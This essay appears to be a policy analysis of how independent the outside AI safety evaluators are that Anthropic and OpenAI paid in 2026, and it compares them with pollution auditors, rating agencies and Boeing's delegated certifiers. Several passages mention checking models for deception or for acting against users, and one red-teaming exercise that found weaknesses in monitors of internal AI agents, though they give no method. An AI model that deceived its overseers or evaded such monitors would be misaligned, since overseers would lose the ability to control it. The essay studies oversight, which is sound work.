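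The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share a document he should have withheld, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell what happened here. But the effect on colleagues depends little on who is right, because engineers at OpenAI now know that someone lost his job after dealing with METR and that he says those dealings were the reason given.

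OpenAI announced its rules on employee conversations five weeks later. The rules could be read as a way of controlling what staff say, but they could also protect staff, because an employee on the list knows that talking to an evaluator is allowed. OpenAI also chose METR for one of the pilots, which suggests it had not set out to end the relationship. The list would reassure employees more if OpenAI also promised not to punish anyone for an honest conversation with an evaluator.

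### Narrow access

Nightingale, an AI safety research group, has criticised the OpenAI pilots in detail. Its founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She also pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who had no access to Slack and could talk only to colleagues on a list would hardly be able to do the job.

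Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. This is a reasonable defence of the pilots, though not of Altman's promise. An evaluator who wants to know whether a training run produced a deceptive model may learn more from the run's records than from thousands of chat messages. But an evaluator given access claim by claim can examine only the problems someone has already thought of, whereas people with an employee's access also come across other problems by accident.

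OpenAI also told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It was right about the standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. Their absence explains why OpenAI might start small, but Altman knew about it in September and made the promise anyway. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, partly because he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

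Apollo Research's statements support Nightingale. Apollo called for the same access as employees have, but accepted less seven weeks later. By early December it was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

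An evaluator in this position can refuse the terms and learn nothing, or accept them and put its name on a study that may not answer the question. Accepting is more defensible because Apollo has the right to describe the limits. An inconclusive report is also useful if the evaluator explains why it is inconclusive and OpenAI does not later cite it as evidence that the models are safe.

### Small teams and close ties

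Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that its people are close to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's work at Anthropic this autumn used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In that time METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. If Apollo's six people work full time at OpenAI for four months, they will put in more than 100 person-weeks.

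These are small numbers for judging how a company with thousands of employees does its research. METR could do this because Anthropic had already collected most of the data. A small team can analyse a company's records but cannot easily check that they are complete. Gyges is therefore right about size, at least on questions where the company might have a reason to mislead.

Gyges is also right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, as every developer in the table could. METR would survive the loss, because it also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in piloting risk assessments. A company that wanted to avoid the embarrassment of expelling METR could let the agreement lapse or grant a little less access each time.

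The evidence on close ties is more favourable to METR. When METR compared Anthropic's private estimates with its public ones in November, METR published the difference. Friendship with the people one evaluates could still make an evaluator more lenient without anyone noticing, and nobody can count the criticisms that METR's staff decided not to make.

### An unwelcome finding

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of progress because of AI as a threshold. METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible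 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider with only the public report could not have made this criticism.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they had not.

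The other document was METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that improvement had sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

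METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which leaves room for disagreement about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. If the threshold requires AI alone to double the rate of progress, Anthropic has not crossed it, because AI has raised the rate to only 1.72 times its old level. If total progress must double and AI must plausibly be the main cause, Anthropic has crossed it, because progress has about doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, favours the second reading. Her account of the framework supports this, since she describes one test for whether overall progress has doubled and a separate test for whether AI plausibly explains it.

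Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She notes that Anthropic had removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of the continuing acceleration. Even METR staff who had not seen the unredacted version therefore had to take this part of the argument on trust.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. This reason is credible, since competitors would want methods for making AI research faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge how good the missing evidence is. AP (2026) told its readers that the analysis came from "an independent monitoring group", and many of them will have seen that description but not the redaction notice.

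The redactions also made it easier for Anthropic to set aside METR's finding when it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Critics of that decision could cite METR's conclusion but could not examine most of the evidence for it, while Anthropic had all of it.

The finding may have suited Anthropic. In September, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, he named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern, and METR's headline figure supported his argument. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its share prospectus, from the same week, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company has legal reasons to be frank in a prospectus, so Anthropic might have made much the same admission without METR.

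The review of the August risk report is better evidence of independence than the headline figure, because Anthropic had little to gain from it. The review suggested that the company had said a threshold had not been crossed when its private estimates were less certain. METR published the review under its own name a week after its staff finished their work at the company. This is only one case, and METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access, but a developer that wanted only reassurance would have stopped the review.

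### Scoring the explanations

Each explanation for why developers bring in outsiders predicts something about the terms, and the agreements fit some of these predictions better than others.

| Explanation | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau-shaping | Developers set the scope, and METR chooses its own methods | Developers negotiate publication closely and spend staff time on supervision |
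| Blame avoidance | Developers choose respected evaluators and control the evidence | Evaluators can reveal that control, and Anthropic let METR criticise it |
| Signalling | Developers announce the agreements and give up control over conclusions | OpenAI gave less access than Altman had publicly promised |
| Scarce expertise | Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers | The other evaluators' main product is a public report |
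| Legal preparation | OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting the White House accord | Both companies went further than the accord required |

Bureau-shaping explains these agreements poorly. An executive who wanted to get rid of dull work would not set up a system in which somebody has to approve each evaluator, keep a list of employees, attest to what they say and read every report for secrets. This adds new management work to the testing that the companies still do themselves.

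The signalling explanation fits Anthropic's agreement with METR best, because everyone can see whether METR published a conclusion. Evaluators' rights to disclose limits are harder to explain as a calculated signal. A developer that cared only about appearances would let evaluators publish their conclusions but forbid them to mention what it had removed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators mention removals, which makes the signal more accurate but less flattering to the developer.

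The case for blame avoidance is stronger at OpenAI, where managers control who talks to Apollo and what Apollo may repeat. But a wish to protect trade secrets or ordinary caution could produce the same rules, and OpenAI's evaluators have yet to report. The refusals described in Apollo's and Transluce's reports should help to distinguish these motives. A company protecting trade secrets would mostly refuse requests for valuable technical details, while one avoiding blame would also refuse to confirm embarrassing facts of no use to a competitor, such as who ignored a warning.

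## What has made paid evaluators more independent in other industries, and has AI policy copied it?

Every outside evaluator at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was chosen by the company it examined. Pollution auditors and credit rating agencies have worked on similar terms for decades, and some aircraft makers have certified much of their own work. Their experience helps show which reforms make evaluators more honest and which seem promising but don't.

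### When an honest report pays

An evaluator that hopes to keep a client has a financial reason to report honestly if

*c × K > b × V*

On the left, *c* is the chance that someone discovers a falsely favourable report, and *K* is what the evaluator would then lose in penalties and reputation. On the right, *b* is how much an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the value of the client's future business. For an evaluator that takes no fee, *V* is the value of continued access. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model rating agencies in much the same way, with each agency weighing the fee for a favourable rating against the reputation it would lose if the investment later defaulted.

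An example with invented numbers shows how the condition can fail. Suppose an evaluator values a developer's future business at $6 million, including $1 million for the jobs the evaluator's staff might later get there. An honest, unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing all this by 50 percentage points, so its expected cost is $3 million. Softening the report would carry a 10% chance of discovery, which would cost the evaluator $12 million. The expected cost of softening is therefore only $1.2 million, so the evaluator does better by softening the report.

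| Reform, on its own | What changes | Business put at risk by honesty | Expected cost of being caught | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | Nothing | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | No |
| A third party assigns the evaluator | *b* falls from 50% to 5% | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| A common fund pays, but the developer still chooses | Nothing | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | No |
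| Rotation after one more year | *V* falls to $2 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Just |
| Cooling-off period before staff can join the developer | *V* falls to $5 million | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Repeat checks | *c* rises to 30% | $3.0 million | $3.6 million | Yes |
| Loss of licence for a false report | *K* rises to $35 million | $3.0 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Protected publication, so that outsiders can examine the work | *c* rises to 20% | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | No |

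Different numbers would change the last column, but each reform would still affect the same term. A common fund achieves little if the developer can still replace an evaluator it dislikes. Rotation would also have less effect than the table suggests if a reputation for leniency helped the evaluator win other clients.

The inequality doesn't account for laziness, since an evaluator with no reason to please anyone may still skip the difficult tests. Bolton and colleagues find that flat fees paid in advance remove a rating agency's reason to inflate ratings, but may also weaken its incentive to do careful work. Someone therefore still has to check evaluators' work, even when clients have no leverage over them.

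### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned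 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would look plausible. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

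The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little if plants still choose their auditors and prefer lenient ones.

Gujarat's old system had several safeguards that reformers often recommend. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still misreported on a large scale, which suggests that licences and rotation are weak remedies when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

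AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way, partly because two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. Engineers in Gujarat, by contrast, could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar readings. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, enough to assign auditors at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier models together have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work.

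### Who pays for bond ratings

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category and no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest.

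Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. S&P had the most business to lose on the first group, and borrowers had the most to gain on the second, as the inequality would predict.

S&P's higher ratings may still have been more accurate, since it could have been too harsh before 1974. Comparing them with Moody's ratings does not show which agency was right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares ratings with later defaults and finds that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely after they began charging borrowers. Perhaps borrowers shared more information with an agency they were paying, or the fees paid for more analysts. Both findings could be true if the new fees led to better analysis and some leniency. AI developers could similarly argue that the evaluators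 they invite in learn more than evaluators without access.

Having someone else pay for an evaluation may only change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research offering preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors favour those investors' interests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or business customers could pay for AI audits. An insurer is a promising payer because it wants to know the risk before it sells a policy, but a bank that has already built its services on a model might not welcome a public warning about it.

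Borrowers can also shop for ratings. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a borrower sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published, and can try another agency if the rating disappoints. Two agencies give the borrower more chances to do this than one, so competition can leave investors worse informed. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which borrowers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues calculate that paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but stops the shopping only if the agency must also publish every rating a borrower requests.

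OpenAI's promise never to make an assessor's payment depend on the result has the same gap as Cuomo's plan. It also follows that having more AI evaluators, which almost everyone in the field wants, could make them more lenient if developers can choose among them and leave some reports unpublished.

Investors eventually learn which bonds default, and can compare thousands of past ratings with the outcomes. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be much rarer, so an evaluator could miss serious dangers for years without anyone noticing. Reputation alone is therefore likely to discipline AI evaluators less than it disciplines rating agencies, whose record before the 2008 financial crisis was already poor.

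### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in the first crash that sensor gave a false reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check whether a design meets FAA requirements. These "authorized representatives" act on the FAA's behalf but stay on the manufacturer's payroll. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's engineers, including the plans that covered the MCAS flight-control system, according to a government audit described in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of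 FAA oversight*.

The representatives knew the product in detail and had daily contact with the people building it, which is what embedded AI evaluators ask for. But the House Transportation Committee found that in several instances they "failed to disclose important information to the FAA", as quoted by AirInsight. Business Jet Traveler reports that a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

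The FAA gave in to similar pressure despite being a public body. The House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's *Final Committee Report* blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the government audit also criticised the FAA's oversight of its delegates.

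The case shows that people with full access can know about a problem without anyone who could act on it finding out. One aircraft cannot show how often delegation fails, however, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which carried out the audit, credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record.

Embedded AI evaluators are better protected from the company they assess than Boeing's representatives were, because a different organisation employs them and a developer cannot end their careers by dismissing them. But they lack a regulator like the one Boeing's representatives could report to, which had the legal power to ground an aircraft. Apollo's team at OpenAI can report only to OpenAI's executives and the public.

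Aviation also has detailed safety standards, but they did not prevent the 737 Max crashes. According to the committee's report, as quoted in CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, the FAA found that the plane complied with existing standards although it was "demonstratively unsafe". AI evaluators have far fewer agreed standards. An evaluator that checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework could likewise approve a dangerous model.

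### Assigning evaluators and pooling their fees

Kalkar and colleagues have proposed a scheme for AI that is close to the Gujarat reform. A law would make developers pay fees in advance into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would choose who does each evaluation. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, their methods and the access they need. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but could not choose a replacement.

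The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid bonuses for finding more failures, since such bonuses could lead an evaluator to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonuses avoided that problem by rewarding agreement with a second measurement, but this approach requires the second measurement to be reliable.

Parts of this scheme exist elsewhere. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the agency makes the decision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to examine a financial firm and make the firm pay. The British arrangement would be simpler to copy because it needs a regulator but no fund.

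Developers could also create a weaker version voluntarily. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust when it runs low. A similar trust would make it harder for an AI developer to punish an evaluator by cutting its current funding, but the developer could still let the money run out later.

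The main drawback of assignment is that the administrator may have no choice of evaluator. If only two groups can test a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and one of them helped to write the developer's own tests, the administrator has to assign the other. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors, which helps with gaps in expertise but does not increase the number of specialists. An evaluator new to the developer would also need time to learn its systems, and might miss things that METR would notice after several rounds with the same company.

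A fund also needs a trustworthy administrator, because a government that controlled the administrator could send a sympathetic evaluator to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and an outside accountant audit it each year, but they acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

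Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, recommend no particular way of paying evaluators because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They want research to begin urgently, with progress towards replacing the current payment model by the end of 2026. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, has said it would prefer pooled or government funding.

### Checking the evaluators

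Repeat checks could begin without a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to review a random selection of evaluations, as well as the most important ones and those that attract credible complaints. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviews audits of American companies in a similar way. Under their proposal, an evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly could lose its official status. A reserve would pay for second evaluations, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator could block. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards the government would approve.

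Unsettled methods make these checks risky for honest evaluators, because a second team may get a different result even if the first did nothing wrong. Let *f* be the chance that a check wrongly discredits an honest report. An evaluator now gains from honesty only if

*(c − f) × K > b × V*

In the earlier example, repeat checks raised *c* to 30%, with *K* at $12 million and $3 million of business at risk. The evaluator then does better by reporting honestly only if *f* is below 5%. If checkers wrongly discredited one honest report in ten, the left side would fall to $2.4 million and the evaluator would again do better by pleasing the developer.

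Checkers could keep *f* low by judging how the first team worked instead of requiring the same score. They could ask whether the evaluator followed its plan and explained any changes, and whether its records support its conclusions. METR halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities after reading records of the model's attempts, and another team could reread those records without new access to the model. Checking this way would take much less time than a full repeat. If a fifth of evaluations needed a full repeat, the field would need about a fifth more testing time from people who are already scarce.

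### Rotation, cooling-off and AEF-1

Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating assignments among qualified evaluators so that the same group does not get all the work. There is little evidence for rotation, and Gujarat's three-year limit failed. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the US did not adopt it in its 2002 accounting reforms.

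Rotation also conflicts with what many people want from embedded evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, partly because evaluators who already know a company's systems can investigate an accident faster. A developer that changed evaluators every year would lose much of this benefit. If the field had enough evaluation groups, a developer could instead use two at once and replace them at different times, which would also give each a chance to notice what the other had overlooked.

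Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for individuals who move between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to evaluate it leniently now, and one who left it last year may have to evaluate her own work. But recent employees often understand a developer's systems best, and many experts hold shares in AI companies that they cannot easily sell.

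Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise. A lead auditor could not own shares directly in the company under audit, but a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. They admit that the lead auditor might be only a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings could help, because their own reputations would be at stake.

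Limits on revenue from one client are also harder to apply in AI. Rules in other fields treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. An evaluator that works only on frontier models has so few possible clients that it could hardly stay below either limit. A strict rule would favour large consultancies such as Accenture, even though Accenture has other reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This would remove a serious conflict of interest but take away income that a small evaluator might need.

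The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluation and research groups founded in December 2025, has included some of these ideas in a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on an evaluation's results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio follows AEF-1 in its assessments and adds rules of its own. Apollo Research has separate norms. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation and refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

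Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 without waiting for a law, and its disclosures put little burden on them. But if an evaluator discloses that it gets half its income from one developer, readers learn only that *V* is large, and the evaluator still has just as much to lose. Under AEF-1, the developer also still chooses the evaluator and can pick one that has not adopted the standard.

### Protected publication

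Boeing's representative raised a concern inside the company, but it did not reach the regulator. Charnock and colleagues' proposals for embedded evaluators would make such a failure less likely. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and have the final say over its text. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then have to publish a plan stating which recommendations it accepted.

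Charnock and colleagues also propose sending serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Once the practice matured, evaluators could take especially serious concerns to a government body if everyone else had failed to deal with them. Embedded AI evaluators currently lack this last route. Boeing's representatives had it but did not always use it, so a duty to warn the government may achieve more than a right to do so.

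Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September, before it announced its agreement with OpenAI. The principles centre on testing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. If a developer said that its monitors caught dangerous behaviour by its AI agents, an evaluator would test that claim and publish the result, so readers could easily see what the evaluator had checked. But a developer might make no claim about the thing that later goes wrong.

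Developers have reasons to resist strong publication rights. Charnock and colleagues list the risk to trade secrets, the staff time assessments take, and the fear that an evaluator will uncover wrongdoing that leads to a lawsuit. Companies may respond to such rights by showing evaluators less. That would be a loss, because deep access has already proved useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

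Two proposals would discourage developers from withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by hiding the relevant files. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator with binding powers decide which reasons are good, which is probably fairer than leaving the decision to either side, though it could be slow when a launch is close.

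### What the laws adopt

Legislators have mostly copied compulsory audits and official approval of evaluators.

| Measure | Status | Requirement | Remedy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers must retain an independent auditor every year | Regular audits by competent, "financially independent" auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Public registration |
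| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would undergo assessment every six months | Regular assessments by federally licensed evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary for companies to sign | Signatories must have qualified external evaluators test their models | Regular use of outside evaluators |

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states because it makes audits compulsory, so developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite an auditor. But the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, so the company apparently still chooses who audits it. An auditor who owns no shares in the company may still want next year's contract, so *b* and *V* could remain large.

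The Illinois audit also checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit even if its models were unsafe, just as the 737 MAX was certified despite being unsafe.

California's registry will at least show who is working as an AI auditor and would make it easier to trace auditors with bad records. Registration does not raise *K* much unless the state can remove an auditor and clients care about removal. California's separate scheme under SB 813 allows suspension, but it is voluntary for developers, as is Connecticut's pilot. A bill in Ohio, HB 628, would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete.

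The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessment with a federal licence. It would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop evaluation standards, which could make honest evaluators less likely to disagree. A licence gives an evaluator more to lose, but only if someone discovers a false report. Auditors in Gujarat also had licences to lose. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills lists none that pools fees or has a third party assign the evaluator, the parts of the Gujarat reform that directly weaken a client's hold over its evaluator.

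The EU Code requires independent external evaluators but leaves signatories to find them. Brundage and colleagues note that the duty applies only if a company can find qualified ones. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could also excuse a company that made little effort to look. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January.

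Better evaluators may change little if nobody acts on their findings. Factories in Gujarat reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This would stop officials from blocking models over trivial faults, but an evaluator that found a serious danger below that threshold would have to rely on the developer to fix it.

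Testing by the US government avoids some of these problems, because a government tester does not need a developer's fees and the government can keep a model off the market. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

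The administration has been less open with the public. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. If officials gave way to a developer as the FAA's managers gave way to Boeing, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.
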